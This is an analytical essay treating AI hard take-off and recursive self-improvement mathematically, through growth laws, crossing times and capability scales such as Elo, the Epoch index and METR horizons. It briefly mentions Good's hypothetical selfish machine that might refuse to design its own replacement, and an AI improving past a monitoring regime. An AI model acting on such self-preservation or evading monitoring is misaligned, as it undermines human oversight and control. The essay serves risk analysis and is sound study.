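# Hard take-off as a mathematical question

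## What hard take-off means and how it can be stated formally

A hard take-off is a transition from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI that happens too quickly for people to respond. It is also called a fast take-off or, less formally, "foom", and writers put the time limit anywhere from minutes to months. Most of them have in mind one mechanism, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems contribute to the research that produces better AI systems. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses that term for everything from research that people still do almost entirely themselves to research with no people in it, including loops whose gains soon fade. In this broad sense, recursive self-improvement has already begun, since AI systems now help write the code for new ones. Whether it leads to a hard take-off depends on how fast the loop runs and how much each round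 adds.

The speed of take-off matters for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a lasting collapse of humanity's prospects. Ord expects a faster loop to raise AI capabilities sooner than it improves safety research, deliberation inside companies or society's ability to respond. If each new model is a larger jump over the last, people also lose the chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly argues that institutions were built for a much slower pace of change, which left time for long deliberation and trial and error.

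Ord adds that the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind would widen, which makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely. A system with a three-month lead is 19 per cent more capable than its rival if capability doubles every year, and about 8,000 times as capable if it doubles every week.

### Good's argument and its missing premises

Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) traces a version of the idea to Alan Turing, who thought in 1951 that machines would soon outstrip human powers once they could think. The version usually quoted comes from I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on early computer designs. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though many later writers date it to 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Good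 argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

It is fairly safe to infer that the first ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, because people designed the first and it surpasses people at design. The inference still has a gap, because Good compared his machine with any one person, while teams and whole industries design computers. Good also applied the word "unquestionably" to much more than this first step.

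As Ord points out, Good took for granted that the process repeats, with each new machine designing a better one. Repetition alone does not produce an explosion either. Suppose the first new machine improves on its parent by one unit, the next by half a unit and the next by a quarter. If the gains keep halving, the total never reaches two units, even though the improvements never stop. Good needed the gains to stay the same size, or at least not to shrink this quickly, and he gave no reason why they should.

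He also didn't say how quickly each machine would produce a better successor. If each step took ten years, the process could go on forever and people would still have decades to adjust. In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) defined "explosive" as far faster than anything that had ever occurred in any science. That definition compares the speed with the past but sets no limit in months or years.

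Good's famous paragraph leaves out two premises that appear elsewhere in the same essay. The first is that machine intelligence has no ceiling, which he thought was "odds on". The second is that a machine would be willing to design its own replacement. A selfish machine might not be, so Good proposed letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

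*AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) collects later objections from Walsh, including the question of why the human level should be a threshold. It answers with Tegmark's argument that people can improve their "software" by learning but are stuck with the hardware that evolution gave them, whereas an AI could redesign both. This is a reason why growth could be quick past the human level, but it does not show that growth must be quick, or give a rate.

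### From a blog debate to an open problem

The argument stayed mostly informal for four decades. Solomonoff and Moravec wrote differential equations for it, but Ord calls that literature little known. In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky set the terms of the present dispute in a long series of blog posts, later collected in the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

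Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, that uses its tools to improve its tools and keeps the improvements to itself until it can suddenly dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help it build better computer tools. The team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but by the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users, and he saw no reason why a small team of AI minds would be an exception.

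Yudkowsky's answer was "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. He said that recursivity and the way early advantages accumulate together explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. Hanson replied that he was not sure he understood the word. Neither man gave this speed a number or a symbol in these opening posts, so nobody could calculate how much recursivity a take-off would need.

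Five years later, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) recast the question as one about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much additional mental labour an AI gets back when it spends its mental labour on better algorithms or on more and faster computers. He quoted the philosopher David Chalmers, whose "proportionality thesis" supplies the premise about the size of gains that Good had left out. He also quoted a 2010 survey in which Anders Sandberg found "a notable lack of models" of an intelligence explosion.

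To introduce the problem, Yudkowsky used the example of the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. The behaviour of such a pile depends on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. In Chicago k was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons were released after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same k, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, or 1,200 times as fast.

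Yudkowsky disclaimed any argument by analogy, but he borrowed k as a label for three outcomes:

- In an "intelligence fizzle" (k below 1), performance rises only with the logarithm of effort. Let an AI invest 1,000 units of work and, in base-10 logarithms, get back 3. If it adds those 3 units to its investment, it gets back 3.0013, and further rounds hardly move the figure.
- In an "intelligence combustion" (k slightly above 1), AI joins a world economy that already grows roughly exponentially and gradually raises its growth rate. Yudkowsky placed Hanson here, with a forecast that the economy would come to double in somewhere between a month and a year.
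- In an "intelligence explosion" (k well above 1, with short delays), the first AI to achieve sustained returns rewrites its own software or gets hold of far more hardware, and has no need to wait for new chip factories. This is the case that he called a hard takeoff.

He did not prove that any of these would happen. He asked each side to write down its curve of returns and to say which historical observations would refute it. To simplify the problem, he proposed studying how fast an AI could improve if it tried as hard as it could, leaving aside whether it would want to and whether some monitoring regime would stop it. This takes Good's selfish machine out of the calculation. The answer is therefore an upper limit on speed and cannot serve as a forecast without further assumptions.

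### Definitions by duration, by place and by output

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified take-offs by duration. A slow one takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. A take-off of three weeks fits none of these classes. The larger difficulty is deciding when a take-off starts and ends. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) quotes Bostrom's classes and notes that the criteria for whether a take-off has occurred are generally ambiguous.

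According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, Bostrom measures take-off from human-level machine intelligence to a machine that is "radically superintelligent". Between the two is a "crossover", after which the system's improvement comes mainly from its own work. He defines the rate of change in intelligence as optimization power, the effort that goes into improvement, divided by recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the system. The guide labels this equation true by definition. No observation could refute it, because some value of recalcitrance fits any rate of growth. Bostrom's case for a fast or moderate take-off rests on separate claims about how the two quantities would change. The guide's author, who does not find the case convincing, sets it out in ten steps. He considers the most controversial step to be the claim that a high ratio of effort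 to difficulty would either produce explosive growth before crossover or mean that crossover was close.

Yudkowsky's hard take-off is local as well as fast, since one AI outpaces the rest of the world. Growth can be fast without being local. In a model that Hanson published in 1998, software copies of human brains replace skilled labour, and the whole world economy takes on the order of months to double. Yudkowsky gave no figure for the speed and wrote only that his AI would improve "relatively quickly".

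*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) contrasts a breakthrough within a small group with continuous acceleration, and offers a test that uses only economic statistics. A take-off is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. "Slow" is relative, because a four-year doubling means average growth of about 19 per cent a year.

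Anyone with output figures can apply the test. AI Impacts applied it to the past, looking for times when output doubled in some number of years without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It found a clear case between 4000 and 3000 BC and a probable one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. Both findings rest on rough estimates of prehistoric output, so they are better evidence that the test works in practice than of how often fast take-offs happen.

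Christiano's test is precise, but it measures output, which can change separately from capability. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes AI that improves gradually but hardly affects the total economy until it is close to transforming it. Under the test, this would count as a fast take-off. The opposite error is also possible. If ordinary AI had already doubled world output over four years, a later leap from human level to far beyond it within one month would still count as slow.

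Only Christiano's definition, as it stands, lets anyone prove or refute a claim, and that claim concerns a different quantity. Bostrom's would too if someone fixed its two endpoints. Yudkowsky's still needs endpoints, a time limit, and a measure of one project's lead over all others.

### Crossing time

To state hard take-off formally, let A be the capability measure, the number a model uses to represent how capable AI is. Choose a lower level A₁, a higher level A₂ and a time limit T. The crossing time is the calendar time between reaching A₁ and reaching A₂, and a take-off is hard if the crossing time is less than T. If progress stops permanently below A₂, the crossing time is infinite and the take-off is not hard. Locality can be added as a separate condition where an argument depends on it.

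Some authors already fix a level. A report on take-off speeds from Open Philanthropy, for instance, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that could readily perform about 100 per cent of cognitive tasks, which would serve as A₁. The limit T is the time people need to respond, which depends on who has to respond. An engineer may need an hour to shut down a system and a parliament may need two years to pass a law, so the same sequence of events can be a hard take-off for the parliament but not for the engineer.

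Calculating a crossing time requires a growth law, which is usually a differential equation. A differential equation gives how fast a quantity changes, given its current value. In the models here it is dA/dt = f(A), where dA/dt is the rate at which A rises and f is the growth law. If dA/dt = 0.1A, with time in years, a system at A = 100 is improving by 10 units a year and one at A = 200 by 20 units a year.

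That law produces exponential growth, in which the doubling time is constant. Here A takes 6.9 years to double, whether from 100 to 200 or from a million to two million.

Super-exponential growth eventually outgrows every exponential curve because its percentage growth rate rises without limit. One of Ord's examples is dA/dt = A log(A). If A starts at 10, it reaches 100, then 10,000, then 100 million in equal steps of time, with each step squaring the previous value. A is still finite at every date.

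Singular growth goes further and passes every finite level before some finite date. Take dA/dt = A²/8, with A starting at 1 and time in years. A reaches 2 after four years, 4 after six, 8 after seven and 16 after seven and a half, and it exceeds any given number before the end of the eighth year. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to do this. The model fails at some point before the critical date and is useful only while it still fits. If A were world output, this curve would still count as a slow take-off under Christiano's test, because the four-year doubling from 1 to 2 ends before the one-year doubling from 4 to 8 begins.

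Ord gives the formula that connects a growth law to a crossing time. A small gain dA takes a time equal to dA divided by the current rate f(A), and adding up these times from the lower level to the higher one gives

crossing time = ∫ dA / f(A), taken from A₁ to A₂.

For exponential growth, the crossing time is the number of doublings times the doubling time. A thousandfold rise is about ten doublings, so it takes ten years if A doubles every year and ten weeks if A doubles every week. On the singular curve above, the same rise from 1 to 1,000 takes just under eight years. With a limit of six months, the weekly exponential is a hard take-off and the singular curve is not, even though only the singular curve becomes infinite in finite time. Raising the lower level from 1 to 100 cuts the singular curve's crossing time to 26 days, which is within the limit, so whether the same growth law counts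 as a hard take-off can depend on the lower level chosen.

Growth laws depend on elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 per cent and the others stay fixed. If 1 per cent more researchers, with the same computers, yield 0.4 per cent more progress a year, the elasticity is 0.4. If it stays at that value, doubling the staff raises progress by about 32 per cent. The pace of AI progress also has an elasticity with respect to capability, which is 1 in the exponential example and 2 in the singular one.

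Nobody knows the true growth law, so claims about take-off have to cover many models. A model is admissible if it agrees with physical law and with the evidence so far. A hard take-off is possible if at least one admissible model has a crossing time below T, and impossible if none does. It is likely if most of the probability lies on models with a crossing time below T. One example is enough to prove possibility, so such a proof means little if the standard for admitting models is loose. Proving impossibility is far harder because it requires showing that the crossing time is at least T in every admissible model.

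Suppose that only three models remain, with crossing times of two months, five years and forty years, and let T be six months. A hard take-off is then possible. Two people who accept all the same theorems can still disagree about whether it is likely, if one gives the two-month model a probability of 10 per cent and the other gives it 70 per cent.

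## The scale on which capability is measured

A growth law needs a number for how capable AI is. To assign one, people must first agree on which of two systems is more capable, and even that can be disputed. Ord cites the AI researcher François Chollet, who holds that intelligence is the ability to learn a wide range of skills efficiently. By that standard, a program that plays decent chess after 100 practice games could rank above one that plays superbly after a billion. A benchmark would rank them the other way round, because it scores a system by the share of tasks it completes.

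People can agree on which AI models are more capable without agreeing on how much more capable they are. Suppose that a company releases one model a year and everyone accepts that each is better than the last. If four successive models are labeled 1, 2, 3 and 4, progress looks linear. With the labels 1, 2, 4 and 8 it looks exponential, and with 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875 it appears to slow toward a limit. All three sets of labels fit the agreed order. The claim that AI progress is exponential therefore has no definite meaning until someone defines a unit of capability.

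The forum post *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* uses temperature to show what a good scale would need. Going from 1 to 2 degrees Celsius is the same increase as going from 2 to 3, so differences are meaningful. But 2 degrees is not twice as hot as 1 degree, because the Celsius zero is arbitrary. Ratios make sense only on a scale such as Kelvin, which starts at absolute zero. A claim that AI progress is speeding up needs meaningful differences, and a claim that it is exponential, or that one model is ten times better than another, needs a true zero as well. Exam marks don't measure ability on a scale with either property, so a pupil who gets six out of ten is not 50 per cent better at maths than one who gets four.

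### Chess ratings

Even in chess, which has an unusually good scale, progress looks linear or exponential depending on which version of the scale people use. In the Bradley–Terry model, each player has a strength, and the odds that one player beats another are the ratio of their strengths. Leaving draws aside, a player of strength 30 beats a player of strength 10 three times out of four. The Elo rating is the logarithm of this strength, scaled so that a 400-point difference corresponds to odds of 10 to 1.

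Suppose that a chess program starts level with a fixed opponent and gains 100 Elo points a year. Its rating grows linearly, but its odds of winning grow exponentially, reaching 10 to 1 after four years, 100 to 1 after eight and 1,000 to 1 after twelve. Ord complains about papers that describe chess AI as improving "only linearly" compared with AI in other fields. The same progress could equally be called exponential, and he thinks it unclear which description is better.

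### What survives a change of scale

Some features of a growth law don't depend on the choice. Suppose that A follows the power law dA/dt = kA^p and that someone else reports B = A^c, with c positive. By the chain rule, dB/dt = cA^(c−1) × kA^p. Writing A as B^(1/c) gives

dB/dt = ckB^q, where q = 1 + (p − 1)/c.

If p is 2, the square root of A has a growth exponent of 3 and the square of A has one of 1.5. An exponent of 1.5 therefore means little without a stated scale. But q exceeds 1 exactly when p does, because q − 1 is p − 1 divided by a positive number and so has the same sign. Two people who differ only in whether they use A or a positive power of A will therefore agree on whether growth is slower than exponential, exponential or singular.

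Taking a logarithm changes more. If B = log A, then dB/dt is f(A)/A, the percentage growth rate of A. Three growth laws show the effect:

| Growth law for A | How A grows | Growth law for B = log A | How B grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| dA/dt = kA | exponentially | dB/dt = k | linearly |
| dA/dt = A log A | super-exponentially, but finite at every date | dB/dt = B | exponentially |
| dA/dt = A² | to infinity by a finite date | dB/dt = e^B | to infinity by the same date |

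On Ord's curve dA/dt = A log A, capability grows super-exponentially when measured by A. Measured by log A, the same system grows exponentially, because log A doubles in the fixed time it takes A to square.

Singular growth remains singular when capability is measured by log A. On the curve dA/dt = A²/8, A passes every finite level within eight years. Each doubling of A adds one unit to its base-2 logarithm, so the logarithm passes every finite level by the same date. More generally, the condition on f(A) that separates singular growth from slower kinds gives the same result for A and for log A.

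The time between two particular systems does not depend on the scale. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, dates GPT-4 to March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to June 2024, a gap of fifteen months whatever capability scores the two models are given. A crossing time is likewise independent of the scale if its endpoints are descriptions of what a system can do, but not if the claim is about a ratio, such as a thousandfold rise. In chess, a thousandfold rise in strength is a gain of 1,200 Elo points, which is different from multiplying the Elo rating by a thousand.

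### Singularities that belong to the measure

Ord calls two measures "similar" if each grows without bound whenever the other does. A is similar to its logarithm and to all its positive powers, so if growth is singular in one of these, it is singular in all of them. A measure with a maximum is not similar to one without, so growth can be singular on one scale but not on the other.

His example is the mean time between failures, a standard engineering measure. A machine that gets 8 per cent of its tasks wrong fails on average once every 12.5 tasks. If its failure rate falls by one percentage point a year, the mean time between failures, A, is 25 tasks after four years, 50 after six, 100 after seven and 200 after seven and a half, and it passes every finite number before the end of the eighth year. It obeys dA/dt = A²/100, a textbook case of singular growth. Over the same eight years, reliability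 rises in a straight line from 92 per cent to 100 per cent, a level that is rare but not paradoxical.

The infinite mean time between failures is a coordinate singularity, a term Ord borrows from physics for an infinity that comes from the choice of coordinates. In 1916 Karl Schwarzschild published a description of a black hole in which a quantity became infinite at the event horizon, and it took decades to establish that his choice of coordinates caused this. The infinity at the centre of the black hole remains in any coordinates, and Ord uses the physicists' term for this kind too, an essential singularity.

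Odds of winning at chess can behave the same way. The best programs now never lose to a person, so their odds against people are effectively infinite. The y-axis post doubts that anyone would call them infinitely better at chess, since they win largely by never making a clear mistake.

The choice of scale matters for one of the best-known measures of AI progress, the time horizon used by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR records how long skilled people need for a set of computer tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a chosen success rate, usually 50 per cent. If a model makes fatal mistakes at a constant average rate, its 50 per cent horizon is about 0.69 times its mean time between failures. As the rate of these mistakes approaches zero, both go to infinity.

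In Ord's account, an infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability at any length on the kinds of task in METR's set. The system might still be poor at learning on the job, learning from few examples or having original ideas, and another system might solve much harder computer problems with much less computing power. Ord adds that a horizon measures duration, not speed, so there is little reason to expect a rising horizon to shorten the cycle of AI research as singular growth requires. METR's tasks also stop at about 16 hours, and it does not vouch for estimates beyond that. Longer tasks would remove this practical limit but not the theoretical limits described above.

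### The Epoch index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which resembles the one behind modern IQ tests. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark is

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α sets how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. If α is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73 per cent and a model two units above it scores 88 per cent. The method fits C, D and α to all the known scores at once, in this case 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Because the benchmarks have some models in common, the method can compare two models that were never tested on the same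 benchmark.

The fit does not determine the scale's zero or its unit. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all and halving every α. Ho and colleagues set the zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older benchmark, which put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The published index stretches and shifts the same scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Ratios between scores therefore have no meaning, and Epoch AI warns that absolute values have none either. But it treats differences as meaningful, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150.

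That defence depends on the S-shaped curve σ. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the curve creates the equal intervals, since other curves can fit the same scores about as well but would space the models differently. The post concedes that this would hardly alter the broad trend. It objects more seriously to the assumption that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, apart from shifting and stretching. People design benchmarks to separate the models available at the time. If new benchmarks covered ever narrower ranges of ability, a real slowdown could look like steady progress, and the method can rule this out only by assuming that the shapes match. Without that assumption, the scores give only the order of the models.

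The index and the time horizon mostly show the same progress on different scales. Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of METR's horizon rises roughly in a straight line with their capability score, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). When Epoch launched the index, five points corresponded to about one doubling of the horizon. At that rate, the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 amount to four doublings, or a sixteenfold rise, so the same progress looks steady on a graph of the index and explosive on a graph of the horizon. According to a calculation in the y-axis post, if the horizon were the true scale of capability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6 would exceed all the progress that came before it. That is hard to believe, but this doesn't prove that the index has the right spacing.

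The index leaves out speed and price. Its benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning and cover only part of the work that people pay for. A highly specialised model can be excellent in its field and still score low.

### Efficiency and intelligence

Many formal models let A stand for algorithmic efficiency, which avoids the problem of measuring intelligence. Algorithmic efficiency has a true zero and a natural unit, since doubling it means reaching the same performance with half the computing power. For example, the training needed to match GPT-2 at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026).

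Efficiency is hard to measure even when it is clearly defined. Ho and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, but their range runs from no fall to a fiftyfold one. Efficiency may not be a single number, because some new algorithms help large training runs much more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals T × min(A, T), where A is efficiency and T is the computing power used in training. If T stays fixed, gains in efficiency stop raising capability once A reaches T.

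Models of this kind usually multiply efficiency by the available computing power to get the amount of AI labour. Doubling A then provides twice as many AI researchers of the same quality. Ord calls such a runaway process an "efficiency explosion" or "labour explosion". He regards it as something of a lower bound on what could happen, because the AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent. But a model that contains only efficiency does not show how much more intelligent those successors would be.

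Ho and colleagues found that, with the algorithms held fixed, capability rises by 0.168 units for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of computing power. The jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was 1.05 units, so a jump of that size would take about 500 times the computing power, or an equivalent gain in efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency provides about a ninth of such a jump. The factor of 500 is uncertain, because 0.168 is an average over three families of models whose separate rates give factors from 190 to 6,300.

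If that logarithmic relation held at every level, singular growth in efficiency would produce singular growth in capability, since the two measures would be similar in Ord's sense. Ord suggests the relation might not hold, because much recent progress came from training on problems whose answers a computer can check automatically. On problems without such a check, performance might level off even with unlimited computing power. Efficiency could then go to infinity in the model while AI remained worse than people at some kinds of thinking.

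### The cost of a fixed set of tasks

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, proposes a measure that resembles a price index. It uses a fixed set of tasks, a fixed standard of quality and fixed prices for resources. For each task, it takes the natural logarithm of the starting cost divided by the present cost, and the capability x is the weighted average of these logarithms. Suppose two tasks of equal weight each cost 100 dollars at the start. If one now costs 10 dollars and the other 40, x is 1.6, the same as if both costs had fallen to a fifth.

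This ties capability to costs an accountant could check, and it can include work that matters for AI research. However, x cannot count new abilities, because a task that was impossible at the start has no finite starting cost. Developing far superhuman AI would presumably involve many such tasks. Burtsev calls x "a local coordinate for research capability" rather than a universal measure of intelligence.

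His paper also shows how much the time between AGI and superintelligence depends on where a modeller places them on the scale. He rescales x so that present capability is 0 and the limit of the current research approach is 1, and puts AGI at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. The growth law does not determine these values, and he describes them as illustrative. In his baseline, where AI does not speed up research, reaching level x takes 24x/(1 − x) years. AGI therefore arrives after 24 years and superintelligence after 96, a gap of 72 years. Placing superintelligence at 0.7 would cut the gap to 32 years, and placing it at 0.9 would raise it to 192.

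### Is one number enough?

One reason to measure capability with a single number is that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Ho and colleagues explained most of the variation in scores with one capability number per model, with an average R² of 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. They had fitted those numbers to the same scores, so this is a weaker test than predicting new ones. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), a price index for AI services, also estimates one number per model, because no single benchmark covers every model and benchmarks become too easy within a few years. The number's zero and unit are arbitrary, but neither affects the index.

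In some models of take-off, the choice of scale cancels out too. Cunningham and colleagues study a loop in which more efficient algorithms raise capability and higher capability increases research effort. They define capability as the exponential of the Epoch index and estimate that a 1 per cent rise in efficiency raises it by 6.5 per cent. If they had used the tenth root of this measure, the same rise in efficiency would have raised capability by only 0.65 per cent, but each 1 per cent rise in capability would have increased research effort by ten times as much. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration depends only on the product of these two elasticities, which is the same on either scale.

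None of this helps if capability is not a single quantity. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluation, points out that the "ability" in methods like Epoch's is a quantity defined by the chosen statistical model. It is not the same as accuracy, and people who use the word for both can easily misread each other's results. Ho and colleagues also found that models have different strengths. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its overall capability predicted. On GeoBench, which tests the use of images, several Claude models did worse than predicted, while Gemini models did better. Greg Burnham analyzed nearly the same data and needed a second number to explain most of the variation. He called it "Claudiness", meaning good at code but poor at vision and mathematics.

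For hard take-off, using a single number A does more than lose detail, because A represents two different things. In the growth law it is the ability to speed up AI research, and at the upper endpoint it is general ability far above human level. A system could improve quickly in the narrow skills that research needs while its broader abilities lag, and a model with one number cannot represent that. A single number is enough for studying whether the research loop speeds up, provided that it tracks research ability. Calculating a crossing time from the same model also requires showing how research ability translates into the other abilities that define the endpoint, and so far the evidence for this comes only from systems well below the endpoint.

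## How the rate of progress depends on capability

The simplest growth law that lets progress speed up or slow down is the power law dA/dt = kA^p. Here A is the capability that drives AI research, measured on a scale with a true zero. The constant k sets the pace, and the growth exponent p sets how the pace changes as A rises. Each doubling of A multiplies the rate of progress by 2^p, so the rate doubles if p is 1, quadruples if p is 2, and rises by 41 per cent if p is 0.5.

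### Solving the power law

For any p other than 1, the solution is

A^(1−p) = A₀^(1−p) + (1 − p)kt,

where A₀ is the starting level and t is the time since the start. If p is between 0 and 1, A grows roughly as a power of time, for example as t² when p is 0.5 and as t⁵ when p is 0.8. Such growth is slower than any exponential, but it has no ceiling. If p is exactly 1, the solution is the exponential A₀e^(kt).

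If p is above 1, the right-hand side shrinks over time and reaches zero at

t* = 1 / ((p − 1)kA₀^(p−1)).

The left-hand side is now a negative power of A, which can fall to zero only if A goes to infinity, so t* is the date of the vertical asymptote. The term kA₀^(p−1) is the initial percentage growth rate, so the date depends only on that rate and p. A system initially growing at 50 per cent a year reaches its asymptote after two years if p is 2 and after ten years if p is 1.2.

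*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) uses a formula of this kind to calculate a date. Kendiukhov uses processor performance as a crude measure of AI, assumes it doubles every 18 months, and sets the human level at 100 times the present level. While people do the engineering, growth is exponential and AI reaches the human level in ten years. AI then takes over the engineering, the exponent becomes 2, and the asymptote follows 2.2 years later. An error in the human level matters little, since each factor of ten moves the date by five years. The exponent matters more, since a value of 1.2, with the same growth rate at the handover, would make the second stage last 10.8 years. Kendiukhov offers the figures only as an illustration.

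Under the power law, each doubling of capability takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. In the following table, the first doubling always takes a year, and a thousandfold rise is ten doublings.

| Growth exponent p | Each doubling, compared with the last | Tenth doubling | Thousandfold rise | Asymptote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15 per cent longer | 3.5 years | 20 years | none |
| 1 | the same | 1 year | 10 years | none |
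| 1.2 | 13 per cent shorter | 15 weeks | 5.8 years | after 7.7 years |
| 2 | half as long | 17 hours | 2 years | after 2 years |

Any exponent above 1 produces a singularity, but it arrives later as the exponent approaches 1, as Hans Moravec noted in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003). With an exponent of 1.01 and a first doubling that takes one year, the singularity arrives after 145 years. A thousandfold rise takes 9.7 years on that curve and 10.3 years if the exponent is 0.99, even though only the first curve reaches infinity in finite time.

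### Asymptotes and crossing times

If the time limit is six months and the crossing starts at A = 1, none of the four curves in the table is a hard take-off, although two of them reach infinity in finite time. The exponential that doubles every week is a hard take-off because it makes the same rise in ten weeks, even though it has no vertical asymptote.

The crossing time depends only on the growth law between the lower level A₁ and the higher level A₂. Whether the curve has an asymptote depends on the law above A₂, all the way to infinity. If the growth of the curve with p = 2 became linear above A = 1,000, the curve would have no asymptote, but it would still take two years to go from 1 to 1,000. Similarly, changing the growth law of the weekly exponential above 1,000 could give it an asymptote, but the crossing would still take ten weeks. Singular growth is therefore neither necessary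 nor sufficient for a hard take-off.

An asymptote guarantees that, from a high enough starting level, the next thousandfold rise fits within any given time limit. When p is 2, for example, the rise from 10 to 10,000 takes ten weeks and the rise from 100 to 100,000 takes one week. This produces a hard take-off only if the growth law still holds at those levels and human-level AI comes late enough on the curve.

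Progress can also become dangerously fast even if the shape of the curve stays the same. Ord's example is AI that makes research ten times as fast, so that each year brings as much progress as people alone would have made in a decade.

### The condition for singular growth

The power law is only one family of growth laws. For a general law dA/dt = f(A), with f(A) always positive, the time needed to reach infinity is

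t* = ∫ dA / f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity.

Growth is singular if this integral is finite, which Ord calls the blow-up condition. For the power law, the integral is finite exactly when p is greater than 1.

The law dA/dt = A log A fails the condition because the integral of 1/(A log A) is log(log A), which rises extremely slowly but has no upper limit. With natural logarithms, the integral from A = e (about 2.7) to A = 10^100 is only 5.4. A therefore covers that range in 5.4 units of time, but it is still finite at every date. Moravec tried the nearly identical law x(1 + log x) and found a double exponential "without a singularity".

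The rate of progress could be proportional to A log A if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution is proportional to log A because researchers learn a little from one another. According to Ord, the futurist Ray Kurzweil justified the law in this way and preferred it to powers above 1 for two reasons. Kurzweil thought that double-exponential growth was already visible in long-run data, and he found it hard to see how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge. The second reason is weak, because growth under A log A would also exceed the limits of any finite world, just later.

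If the rate of progress follows a power law, A^p, growth is exponential only when p is exactly 1, which economists call a knife edge. A log A looks even more special, since it grows faster than A but eventually more slowly than A^1.01 or any other power above 1. Ord replies that this impression comes from assuming a power law. He also argues that this intermediate kind of growth becomes the normal case when a model treats research as a series of separate rounds.

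A small change in a law can determine whether it is singular. A log A log(log A) has no asymptote, but A(log A)² has one. In practice, a non-singular law can be much faster than a singular one. With k = 1, going from A = 10 to a million takes 1.8 units of time under A log A, which is non-singular, and 10.6 units under A^1.01, which is singular. The singular law gives faster progress only once A passes about 10^281. The observable universe contains around 10^80 atoms, so no physical quantity is likely to reach that threshold.

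### Why a stretch of the curve cannot settle it

The blow-up condition covers all values of A up to infinity, so measurements over a limited range can't show whether a growth law satisfies it. Suppose researchers measure f(A) perfectly from A = 1 to A = 1,000 and find that it equals A². Growth is singular if f(A) continues as A², but becomes exponential if it continues as 1,000A. A law under which A grows slowly through a thousandfold rise can also have an asymptote if growth speeds up enough later. Ord adds that a singular growth law doesn't have to curve upward everywhere, because fast growth in one range can make up for slow growth in another.

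Rising growth rates do not prove that a measure will become infinite in finite time. For example, if a measure A grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after, and the pattern continues, A grows as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. This is faster than exponential growth, and A rises a thousandfold in about a year, but A remains finite at every date.

The present growth rate gives even less information. If AI is improving at 50 per cent a year, laws with p = 1 and p = 2 both fit, because the constant k can be chosen separately for each to match that rate. Kendiukhov makes this point about his own model. He suggests that if AI starts to speed up research before it reaches the human level, the early acceleration might reveal the shape of the curve.

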